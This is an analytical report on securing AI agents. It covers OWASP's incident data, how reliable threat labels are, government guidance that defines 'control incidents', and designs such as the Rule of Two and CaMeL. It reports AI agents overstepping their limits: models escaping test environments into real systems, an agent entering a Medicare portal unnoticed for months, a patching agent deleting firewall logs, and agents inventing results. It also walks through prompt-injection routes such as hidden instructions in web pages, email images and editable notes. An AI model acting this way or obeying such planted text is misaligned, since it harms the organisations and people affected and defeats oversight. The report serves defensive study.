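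Most of the records that the project's announcement, OWASP (2026), describes as "thousands of real-world incidents" are notices about software flaws. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) breaks the 6,639 records down into 6,297 (about 95%) from three public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, a collection of reported AI harms. A vulnerability notice may follow a real attack, but often it records only that a researcher found a flaw and the supplier fixed it. The data is therefore better evidence of which flaws people find and publish than of which ones cause harm.

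Three language models read each record and voted to place it in one of 20 categories or in none. Allowing only one category per record greatly affects the count for prompt injection, because prompt injection is a route to some other harm. If a hostile email leads an assistant to reveal a contract, the record could go under prompt injection or under sensitive information disclosure. A record classified by its consequence is not counted as prompt injection.

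The final order also depends on how OWASP combined the vote with the incident data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agreed. If that means it came second in both, a weighted average of its ranks would be 2. Prompt injection, which came first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, would average at least 3.5 and so would not rank first. OWASP must have combined the vote and the data differently, perhaps using scores that gave prompt injection a wide lead in the vote. Invicti, which sells application security software, attributes prompt injection's first place mainly to OWASP's view that the incident count is misleadingly low.

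### Why few prompt injections are on record

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this account, the defences are working, and the risk would return if organisations stopped funding them.

A prompt injection enters a public database only if an attacker tries it, it succeeds, somebody notices and reports it, and whoever classifies the report calls it prompt injection. A low number can result from any of these steps. More resistant models may be part of the reason, since the better ones resist many attacks that worked two years ago.

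The number of records in a database doesn't show on its own how many attacks succeeded, because victims may not notice or report them all. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts against well-defended agents and 1% succeed. If the victims notice half of those 100 successes and report a fifth of what they notice, the database gains 10 records. Now suppose the agents are poorly defended and 20% of the 10,000 attempts succeed. If the victims notice only 5% of those 2,000 successes and report a tenth of what they notice, the database again gains 10 records, although 20 times as many attacks succeeded.

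Other evidence could help explain why the count of attacks is low. If defences explain it, organisations should have logs of many blocked attempts, and those with weaker defences should suffer more successful attacks. If people are failing to notice attacks, organisations that improve their logs or search their old ones should discover injections they had missed. If people notice attacks but don't report them, a confidential survey or a legal duty to report should reveal many more cases than the public databases contain.

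The evidence gives some support to each explanation. Tests show that the strongest models now resist most borrowed attacks, as the defence effect requires. But successful injections are hard to notice. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer, and poisoned memories can take effect weeks after they arrive. OpenAI took about two months to discover its own agent's access to the Medicare portal. No attacker was involved, but an injected agent would leave the same kind of records to search. Google's survey of the public web suggests that few skilled criminals may have tried injection attacks yet.

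Public catalogues contain little evidence to settle the question. Kumar and colleagues point out that people seldom report controls that worked, and in 390 of their 487 records the sources give no information on how the controls performed. OWASP also applies its reasoning unevenly. It treats a low count of prompt injections as a sign of hidden danger, but accepts a high count of misinformation as a sign of real danger. Both judgements may be right, but a rule that lets any count support a high ranking needs independent evidence. The defence effect remains a reasonable hypothesis until OWASP has data on blocked attempts.

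New reporting laws will only partly help. Constantin (2026) explains in *The hardest AI security problems* that since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. The Act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. A manufacturer must therefore report an exploited flaw in an agent's software, but this rule doesn't require a report when an attacker takes advantage of excessive access that a company gave to a sound product.

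Companies that report more incidents can also look worse. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* collected 253 incidents, of which 53 involved Anthropic and 50 involved OpenAI, far more than any other supplier. Both totals include incidents from the companies' own evaluations, so a company that never examined its test records would have had fewer incidents counted.

The experts' vote can still be a useful guide to priorities, because experts can consider dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, while a count of incidents leaves those out. But the voters include people who work for security companies, and one of the project's leaders, Steve Wilson, is an executive at Exabeam, which sells security products. Voters may also worry most about the threats they read about most.

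### Labels in the US vulnerability database

Agents are a new subject, and experience with ordinary software suggests that labelling threats to them consistently will take deliberate work as well as time. The US government's National Vulnerability Database labels each published software flaw with a type of weakness from a catalogue that MITRE has developed over many years. Labellers are instructed to identify the root cause.

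In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) checked the labels of 15,556 flaws in open-source software against the advisories, the faulty code and the repairs. They used a system built on language models that gathers this evidence and proposes a label, and that had not learned from the official labels. Only 49.7% of the official labels exactly matched the system's. Another 31.4% were defensible alternatives, usually because the catalogue's categories overlap. The evidence contradicted 564 labels (3.6%), and the researchers confirmed 434 of these as errors by hand.

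The system labeled only 85 of 100 flaws correctly in a test with known answers, so the true rate of exact matches may well be higher than 49.7%. The 434 errors are more certain because people checked them.

One common error, also found in the agent schemes, is to label a flaw by its result instead of its cause. In one case, a program reused a number that should have been unique while encrypting data, which allowed attackers to recover a secret key. The database labelled this as exposure of sensitive information, so a search for the encryption mistake would miss the case and a count of information leaks would include it. The written description emphasised the exposed key, and the cause was clear only from the technical evidence. OWASP's three models classified records from their text, much of it from the same kind of advisory, so they may have made similar mistakes.

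The errors would be hard to correct with a simple rule, because the 434 cases needed 384 different corrections, about 95% of which occurred only once. Labels for critical flaws were no more accurate than those for moderate ones. Accuracy varied most with the organisation that assigned the label, which suggests that training and local habits matter. An apparent rise in one type of weakness could therefore simply reflect a different organisation doing more of the labelling.

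### What a blinded agreement study would need

Researchers normally test a classification by having at least two people label the same cases independently. They report how often the labels match, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. If *p* is the observed share of matches and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The correction matters most when one label is very common. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, two people labeling the cases matched 99% of the time on one question, but kappa was about zero because nearly every case had the same label.

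The same survey shows that coders can disagree about which attacks to count as well as how to label them. Working from the same literature, one coder identified 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 different attacks, fewer than half, appeared on both lists. The survey measured agreement on labels only for those 164, so its scores don't reflect the disagreement over which attacks to list. The coders chose the same main class of attack 79% of the time, with a fairly good kappa of 0.75. They agreed on which part of the system a safeguard should protect only 41% of the time, with a kappa of 0.37.

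People also seem to agree less about how an agent failed than about where the problem came from or what harm it did. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe agent sessions. Their answers matched the final labels about 85% of the time for the source of the risk and for the harm. Two of the students matched the final labels only 70% and 60% of the time for how the agent failed. To choose a remedy, an organisation often needs to know how the agent failed.

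Narrow categories and clear rules can produce better results. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted failures of ordinary AI services into four root causes. Two people labelled a pilot sample, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. A later check on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89, though with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 1. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement on 20 AI failures, but that sample is too small to rule out disagreement in one case in eight. In two of the 20 cases, a model had invented legal advice or citations, and the cause and the consequence pointed to different labels. Both labellers chose the consequence, so a count of causes based on their labels would have been wrong about those two cases.

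A good study of agent incidents could take its cases from the Agent Incident Registry, whose records already have sources attached. At least three coders who did not design the scheme and have no stake in selling defences would receive the same documents for each case. They would not see the registry's labels or one another's. They would first practise on a pilot sample, and the researchers would revise the rules before giving them new cases. The main sample should include real attacks, safety failures, vulnerabilities and demonstrations in fixed proportions, because a sample full of simple demonstrations would make agreement look easier than it is.

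The coders should record the route in, the cause, the agent's action and the consequence separately, with "unknown" as an option for each. For the patching agent, they might all agree that an employee made the request, that the agent had unnecessary access and that the organisation lost its logs, even if they would have disagreed about a single label. In a separate exercise, the coders should read raw reports and decide how many incidents the reports describe. The researchers should publish the results for every question before the coders discuss their disagreements.

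A larger sample also gives a more precise estimate of how often the coders agree. If they agree 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 50 cases and between 5 and 6 with 200. A category that covers 5% of incidents would still have only about ten examples among the 200, so the rarest threats would need extra cases.

Language models could do some of this work cheaply, but they can't replace independent people. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* gave two labellers the same instructions and used a third, GPT-5.6 Luna, to settle their disagreements on 134 incidents. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.65 on whether the agent had made the harmful decision. Models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, so they could agree often and still be wrong. Researchers would need to compare a sample of the models' labels with labels from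 people who had examined the technical evidence.

The study should also ask each coder which control they would change first. If coders put the patching case under different headings but would all remove the agent's access to the logs, their disagreement makes no practical difference to the organisation. A heading is too broad to guide a decision if coders agree on it but recommend different controls.

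## What national security agencies tell organisations to do

Organisations have to decide how to use agents before researchers agree on how to classify or count the threats, and many look to governments for advice. The most detailed advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but also explain at length how to secure agents that take high-stakes actions.

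### Who the guidance is for

The agencies wrote for government bodies, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. They divide their advice into four stages and name the main readers of each: developers for design, developers and vendors for development, and vendors and operators for deployment and operation. They suggest that operators, who run agents they may have bought from someone else, also consult the design and development advice when choosing a product. This is sensible because a buyer can rarely change how an agent works. If a vendor has built an agent around one shared key, for example, a hospital can't give each part its own identity, but it can decline to buy the product.

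The guidance is voluntary. Its disclaimer describes the material as general, tells readers to seek professional advice on important matters, and rejects liability for any loss from relying on it.

An appendix lists the ordinary security measures an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents, such as temporary credentials and a tested plan for responding to incidents. In one item, the agencies tell organisations to use only components that "the owner fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts. They probably mean that an owner should understand what a component could do to other systems, since they mention its external effects and the processes it may trigger. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out every language model, because even the developers can't fully explain a model's decisions.

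### Five categories of risk

| Category | Where the danger comes from | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity. | An attacker takes over a procurement agent's broad access. |
| Design and configuration | The organisation adds unvetted components, rarely rechecks permissions or separates its systems poorly. | A customer-support agent keeps relying on an old authorisation decision. |
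| Behaviour | The agent takes a harmful shortcut, misreads a request, deceives someone or obeys an attacker. | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. |
| Structure | Agents, tools and suppliers depend on one another, so a fault or an attack can spread. | A small coordination flaw leads to a data leak. |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out why the system acted or who is responsible. | Several agents share the work of approving a payment, and the payment goes wrong. |

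In the structural example, an accident gives an attacker an opening. Planning, retrieval and execution agents pass tasks to one another with little checking. A small flaw makes them keep replanning and handing over unclear subtasks, and the extra traffic strains the system. Some operations fail, and agents invent results that other agents accept as true. In this state, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends back harmful instructions that compromise another agent. That agent spreads false information and gets into confidential documents. The system loses availability, integrity and confidentiality, and no single bug explains the outcome.

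The scenario is hypothetical, and it could stop at any step. It is still a useful warning against making the software team responsible for accidents and the security team for attacks, because neither would see the whole sequence.

The categories overlap, as they do in other schemes. The agencies describe prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and mention it again under behaviour. They also put the patching agent that deleted firewall logs under behaviour, although excessive privilege made the deletion possible.

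### Advice for each stage

The agencies want developers to limit an agent's freedom at the design stage, before connecting it to real systems. They recommend explicit control flows, which fix the order of certain steps so that the agent can't plan around them. People should be able to watch a task, interrupt it, approve important decisions and reverse the results. Developers should also keep a registry of approved agents and keys, and deny access to any that aren't in it. Agents and services should prove their identities to each other before they exchange anything, so that an attacker can't pose as either.

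The agencies recommend testing agents during development with different tools, at different levels of autonomy, and both with and without other agents present. They also recommend sampling several responses to the same prompt, because an agent that gives one good answer may still give bad ones. For protection after release, they say developers should be able to return an agent to an earlier version that worked properly, and should split the work between roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent that reads material is not the one that acts.

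The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents may provide less protection than it seems to. If each of three agents wrongly approves 10% of harmful payments and their errors are independent, all three will approve only 0.1%. If all three use the same model and receive the same misleading invoice, they could all approve close to 10%. The agencies do not say that the agents should use different models.

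The agencies recommend deploying an agent with little access and autonomy, expanding both if continuous evaluation supports it, and reducing them again after failures. An agent that is uncertain should stop and ask a person. The agencies also recommend putting "do-not-do" rules in the agent's instructions and hard limits in the systems it connects to. The hard limits matter more because written rules leave gaps, as the false police tip showed.

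Once an agent is running, a central service should check its identity and authority for each request. The agencies also recommend monitoring the agent's internal processes and regularly testing whether it can get around its own safeguards. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, based on how likely and how serious harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. This helps keep approval requests rare enough for people to examine each one.

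The four stages contain more than 100 recommendations, and the agencies don't rank them. A large bank may have the staff to work through them all, but a small company could easily spend its time on cryptographic checks while its agent still has access to every mailbox. The agencies repeatedly emphasise least privilege, which suggests that organisations should start there.

### Low-risk tasks only

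Above all, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a task needs an agent. An organisation might use a simpler tool for a repetitive process, or drop the process.

Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. A resilient system keeps some of its functions when part of it fails. Reversibility means that someone can undo an action, and containment keeps a failure from spreading. Reversibility helps much more with altered or deleted records than with leaked ones. An email assistant that archives old messages instead of deleting them saves less space, but its owner can recover a message that it removed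 by mistake. If the assistant sends a confidential contract to a stranger, the owner can't undo the leak.

This restriction makes sense if nobody can reliably detect attacks and no test can show that an agent is secure. The safest policy is then to give agents only work where the worst outcome is tolerable. The agencies largely accept both premises, and they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for it.

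But the agencies don't define a low-risk task, and a strict reading would exclude much of what people want agents to do. Even booking a meeting could be excluded, because an assistant that reads email to arrange it can see any confidential material people have sent its owner. The hospital agent's task, sending patients' records to outside clinics, is clearly not low-risk.

The guidance also opens by noting that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities". This can be consistent with the restriction. For example, an electricity company could use an agent to sort routine maintenance notes without letting it control the grid. The agent would then support critical work through a low-risk task, provided that a missed note couldn't lead to a serious failure.

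Other passages are harder to reconcile with the restriction to low-risk tasks. The agencies explain how to isolate "high-risk agents" and how to approve system resets and the deletion of critical records. An organisation that followed the restriction would have little need for this advice. The agencies seem to be setting a cautious default while trying to reduce the harm from organisations that ignore it. That is reasonable, but it leaves unclear what an organisation should do if it already relies on an agent for sensitive work. Taken literally, the restriction means it should withdraw the agent, but the agencies don't say this outright or explain how to do it safely.

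The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's version of the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified on 10 September, still limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### Threats the frameworks may miss

The agencies say that threat intelligence, meaning organised information about attackers and their methods, is still developing for agents. They note that OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS focus on the weaknesses of language models, while industry reports concentrate on people misusing AI platforms. Some attacks unique to agents may therefore be missing from all of these sources.

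In their deployment advice, however, the agencies recommend OWASP's generative AI project and MITRE ATLAS as up-to-date guides for threat modelling. A team that relied only on these guides could miss the threats the agencies worry about.

The agencies' advice is more consistent on OWASP than on ATLAS. They criticise OWASP's list for language model applications, but their further reading includes its separate Top 10 for agents. They both recommend and criticise ATLAS, without mentioning an agent-specific alternative. The advice makes most sense if both are starting points, to which an organisation should add threats from its own systems.

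The agencies suggest a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst begins with an unacceptable loss, such as a payment to a criminal, and maps everything that can cause or prevent it. This might include the manager who sets the payment rules, the agent that requests the payment and the bank that carries it out. The analyst then considers how each could do the wrong thing, act at the wrong time or fail to act. This can reveal, for example, that the bank checks the agent's identity but nobody checks a supplier's new account number. The analyst can find this gap without knowing whether a false number would come from an injection, a poisoned memory or a typing error.

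STPA therefore suits a field with poor records of past attacks, though the agencies give no results from using it on AI agents. It also depends on the analyst knowing what the agent can do, and an analyst can easily overlook a capability such as sending messages through a calendar invitation.

### The US request for information

In its request of January 2026, NIST took a different starting point from the joint guidance. It set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as faults in authentication, and asked about those that come from putting a machine learning model inside an agent. It divided them into three groups:

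1. Attacks on a model during training or use. An attacker might corrupt the data from which the model learns, or plant an indirect prompt injection in something it reads later.
2. Models with intentional backdoors, which stay inactive until a particular trigger appears.
3. Harmful behaviour by models that nobody has compromised, including specification gaming and the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.

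The first two groups overlap, since an attacker can create a backdoor by corrupting training data. The third shows that NIST regards an agent's unintended behaviour as a possible security risk even without an attacker. The three groups do not include excessive access, the first category in the joint guidance, although NIST mentions least privilege as a remedy and asks how organisations can restrict an agent's environment. The lists differ partly because NIST wanted to learn what was new, whereas the agencies behind the joint guidance wanted to tell organisations what to do.

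NIST accepted comments until 9 March. Among other things, it asked whether any established security practices might be unsuitable for agents, how well organisations can undo an agent's unwanted actions, and which public disclosures might help attackers. Riggs and colleagues summarised the responses in NIST AI 800-5 and found wide agreement that security concerns were holding back the adoption of agents. Respondents wanted the government to promote standards, help organisations share information and explain how to put security measures into practice.

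According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks with additions for agents rather than create a separate set of rules. Amazon, Microsoft and several industry groups took this view. They have an obvious interest in avoiding new obligations, but CSET, a university research centre that does not sell agents, took the same view. Organisations that already use NIST's frameworks would also find additions easier to adopt than a second system. However, this approach works only if the additions cover what is new about agents.

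### Incidents without an attacker

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices and links many of the preparatory measures to items in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. The US government now prefers the term "super intelligence", as Johnson (2026) explains in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. *Key Practices* defines a "super intelligence agent" in almost the same words that NIST used for an AI agent in January, so the definition does not require superhuman abilities.

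The practices followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or thousands of such escapes. The table lists the practices, with a documented case for each stage.

| Stage | Practices | A case that shows why it matters |
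|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff. | A configuration error left Anthropic's hacking exercises connected to the internet. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. | OpenAI took about two months to discover that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity. | Anthropic revised its explanation of several break-ins after re-running the models from the original records. |
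| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. | Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. | OpenAI first told the Australian government 84 days after the Medicare breach, through a public inbox. |

The most important new idea is the "control incident", which occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise limits the operator set on its task or on human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so an agent that passed messages by editing calendar invitations could cause a control incident even if its owner had never written a rule against it, provided the action was significant. The concept fills part of the gap in the statutory definition of an incident.

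The agencies say that the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. The Medicare breach was both, but an unauthorised purchase or a physical movement by a robot could be a control incident without any break-in. The agencies also define a near-miss, which could include finding an open internet connection in a test environment before an agent has used it.

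Prompt injection falls outside the definition. The agencies explain in a footnote that they treat an action caused by an injection as "instructed", because an adversary directed it. For example, if an assistant sends out a contract because of a hidden line in an email, that is an attack on the assistant, but if it sends the contract without being instructed to, that may be a control incident.

The distinction makes sense for analysing causes, but an organisation will usually know that the contract has gone before it knows why, and it has to stop the agent and preserve the evidence either way. The announcement of the practices (NSA, 2026) blurs the distinction by describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". That description would include a hijacked assistant. It would also seem to exclude an escape that affected nobody, which the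 full document counts as a control incident.

The technical advice goes further than the joint guidance in treating the organisation's own agent as a possible intruder. The agencies tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the organisation's security. They recommend restricting communication between agents and using each computing environment only once, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for a later task. Any network access should go through a monitored gateway, preferably to approved addresses only. Organisations should also look for ways an agent could copy a model or run one without being monitored.

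Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading developers depended almost entirely on such monitoring, because people can't read the volume of data that tests produce. Developers would therefore have to change their practice to follow the agencies' advice. People can still test the monitors, examine a sample of sessions and decide what to do about serious alerts. The agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

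The agencies also recommend outside auditors. Critics quoted by CyberScoop argue that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research groups, including METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms will know more about networks and evidence, though the research groups may better understand how models behave when a task looks like a test.

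The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. But NSA strongly encourages all organisations using these systems to adopt the practices. A company with one email assistant has little reason to worry about stolen model weights, but it could still benefit from a list of approved network addresses and a rehearsed shutdown procedure.

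### The people on the receiving end

Most of this advice addresses the organisation that runs the agent. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's approach leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response services and could gain business if more organisations saw themselves as potential victims.

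The practices include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. A gym that notices strange bookings could use this channel if it can tell whose agent made them. But a victim may see only an ordinary-looking connection from a cloud computer, and may not know that an agent was involved. The victim then depends on the agent's operator to discover the incident and get in touch.

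The criticism is therefore fair to the extent that victims depend on voluntary action. In the Philadelphia and Medicare cases, a voluntary coordination practice would have helped only if the companies had detected the incidents sooner and chosen to follow it.

CISA has also called on defenders to contain intrusions by AI agents faster, as government agencies and critical infrastructure faced more widespread AI-driven attacks (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Faster containment limits the damage whether a criminal sent the agent or it escaped from a test, and the victim can start containing it without knowing which happened.

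### Japan, Europe and what is binding

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and considers existing incident response frameworks inadequate for AI. It cites decisions whose reasons nobody can observe and abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. An organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may have to shut down everything, including systems that are working properly. The institute therefore proposes judging AI systems by how well people can see what is happening (observability) and contain it (controllability).

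This is a useful addition to the US practices because it counts an unnecessary shutdown as a harm. If a hospital can suspend only an agent's access to outside email, staff can keep using the agent to find records. The summary of the Japanese framework, also by Japan AISI, is for senior management, incident-response teams and policymakers. It says the document is not a list of best practices, so readers have to work out the technical measures themselves.

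The European Union has taken a legal approach through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products in general. The table compares these positions.

| Source | Can prompt injection be fixed? | Is unintended behaviour a security matter? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | Input controls can partially reduce the risk; no forecast of a lasting fix | Yes, as one of five categories | No |
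| NIST's request, January 2026 | Left open; NIST asks how mature the defences are | Yes, as one of three groups | No |
| US practices, October 2026 | Not their subject | Yes, as the main subject | No |
| Japan AISI | No specific position; assumes that some incidents will happen | Yes, through its concern with abnormal behaviour | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No specific position | Not under the duty to report exploited flaws, which requires an attacker | Yes, for manufacturers |

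The agencies agree more about unintended behaviour than about injection. The joint guidance recommends filters, input checks and a clear order of priority among instructions as layers of defence, but the agencies don't treat them as a full solution. David C, writing for the UK agency that helped write the guidance, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix injection completely.

If he is right, organisations may have to restrict agents to low-risk uses for much longer than the agencies imply. The agencies present this restriction as a precaution until practices and standards mature, but better standards alone would not enable a language model to reliably separate instructions from data. Without that separation, organisations could justify more sensitive uses only if they found ways to limit what a manipulated agent can do.

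Few of the recommendations have legal force. The EU's reporting duty would not cover an agent that deleted its owner's database by mistake. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act will require some organisations to report incidents, but key details remained uncertain in late September, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). The Act's effect on agents will depend partly on whether the final rules cover harm that no attacker caused.

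A customer can still make voluntary advice binding by writing it into a contract. A hospital could require its vendor to keep complete logs, report control incidents within a day and provide a way to suspend one agent without stopping the others. The vendor would owe those duties to the hospital, but not to an outside clinic that received the wrong patient's record.

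## Whether system design can limit the damage when detection fails

Because no detector is fully reliable, some engineers assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model. They let ordinary software decide what the agent may do, so that the worst outcome depends less on what an attacker can persuade the model to do. This is meant to prevent losses, such as a patient's record reaching the wrong clinic, whereas a contract may only settle who pays for them.

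*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering a harmful action. This rule also covers what the agent writes, because an answer can contain text that hijacks another agent or a link that leaks data. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so they recommend deliberately limiting what agents can do.

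A design that assumes the model has been hijacked is also easier to test. *Bounded Agents* (2026) skips the injection and inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's actions, then checks whether the surrounding software blocks it. The result depends mainly on that software and much less on the testers' skill at writing persuasive attacks.

### Three capabilities that should not meet

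The simplest design rule, which needs no new software, is to avoid giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison warned against this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025). An attacker who can get text into the content such an agent reads can tell it to fetch the private data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

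An email assistant has all three, and a single email tool can supply them. The ability to send data out is often the hardest to spot. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by making a web request, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. EchoLeak used an image, and an agent with no email access could leak data through a calendar invitation.

When researchers report such a flaw in a product, the company usually fixes it by blocking the route the data took. But users who connect tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination, and no single supplier can prevent that. The combination can also appear within one product. Willison's collection *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page posing as a technical guide hid instructions in tiny type, which led the tool to collect passwords and code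 from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, builds on Willison's rule. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously and needs at least some supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule differs from Willison's mainly because its last property includes changing things. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete company files, but can't send anything out, would satisfy Willison's rule, which concerns theft, but would break Meta's.

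Meta applies its rule to an email assistant in three ways. The last column adds what each version leaves open.

| What the owner restricts | How the assistant then works | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | It reads email only from trusted senders. | Taking over a trusted sender's account, or getting that sender to forward a hostile message |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox. | Very little, but the assistant is of little use |
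| Changes and communication | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. | Putting false or hidden text into a draft |

An assistant that books meetings with strangers has to read their email, so the third version is the most practical. That version also has to cover calendar invitations, since they carry text to other people. Limiting the assistant to colleagues' addresses would not make it safe, because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, an attacker could have it ask a coworker to approve something risky or ignore an alert. They add that an attacker can hide stolen data in characters that don't show on the screen, so even a careful reviewer might approve the message.

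Meta lets an agent switch between versions within a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. The agent may still be hijacked after the switch, but it cannot send anything out.

Starting a new session, which Meta defines as one with a fresh context, is supposed to remove the hostile text. Yang and colleagues' experiments showed that this fails if the agent has a memory that carries over between sessions. Designers should therefore treat memory as untrusted input if the agent could write to it after reading untrusted text.

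### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Under the Rule of Two, a single hostile email makes the whole agent suspect. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the agent so that hostile text reaches only one part of it. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a tag that records where a piece of data came from and who may read it.

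Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design using a request to send Bob a document that he asked for at the last meeting. The owner mentions that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. Suppose that other people can edit the notes, and an attacker has added a line telling AI assistants to use a different address for Bob. CaMeL would handle the task like this:

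1. A privileged model receives the owner's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and permitted readers.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for Bob's email address. The attacker's line fools this model, and it returns the attacker's address. It can't do anything else, because the interpreter accepts only an email address as the answer.
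4. The interpreter stores the address under a name such as "address" and tags it as coming from the notes. The program can use the name, but the privileged model never sees what it stands for.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool, a small piece of code that looks at the proposed call and its tags and returns "allow" or "deny". This policy requires a trusted recipient. The address came from a file that others can edit and isn't one the owner has approved, so the interpreter asks the owner before sending anything.

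Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, without the tags. That version would have protected the plan but still sent the document to the attacker, because every step was correct except for the address. CaMeL can catch this through provenance tracking, which records where each value came from.

CaMeL's design resembles a parameterised query. The program is complete before the system reads the hostile text, so the text can only fill a slot in it. Unlike a database, CaMeL has to use a language model to decide what belongs in the slot.

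### What the protection costs

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo with those of an undefended agent, both using GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against the undefended agent and never against CaMeL. But when nobody was attacking, CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks, compared with 83.0% for the undefended agent. It also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls.

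When the tasks contained attacks, CaMeL completed 54.5% and the undefended agent 50.0%, since a hijacked agent often leaves its owner's task unfinished. On these figures, CaMeL would complete more tasks than the undefended agent only if attackers interfered with more than about 87% of them. Whether CaMeL is worth using therefore depends on how much damage a successful attack could do.

Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks that several agents had to complete together. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

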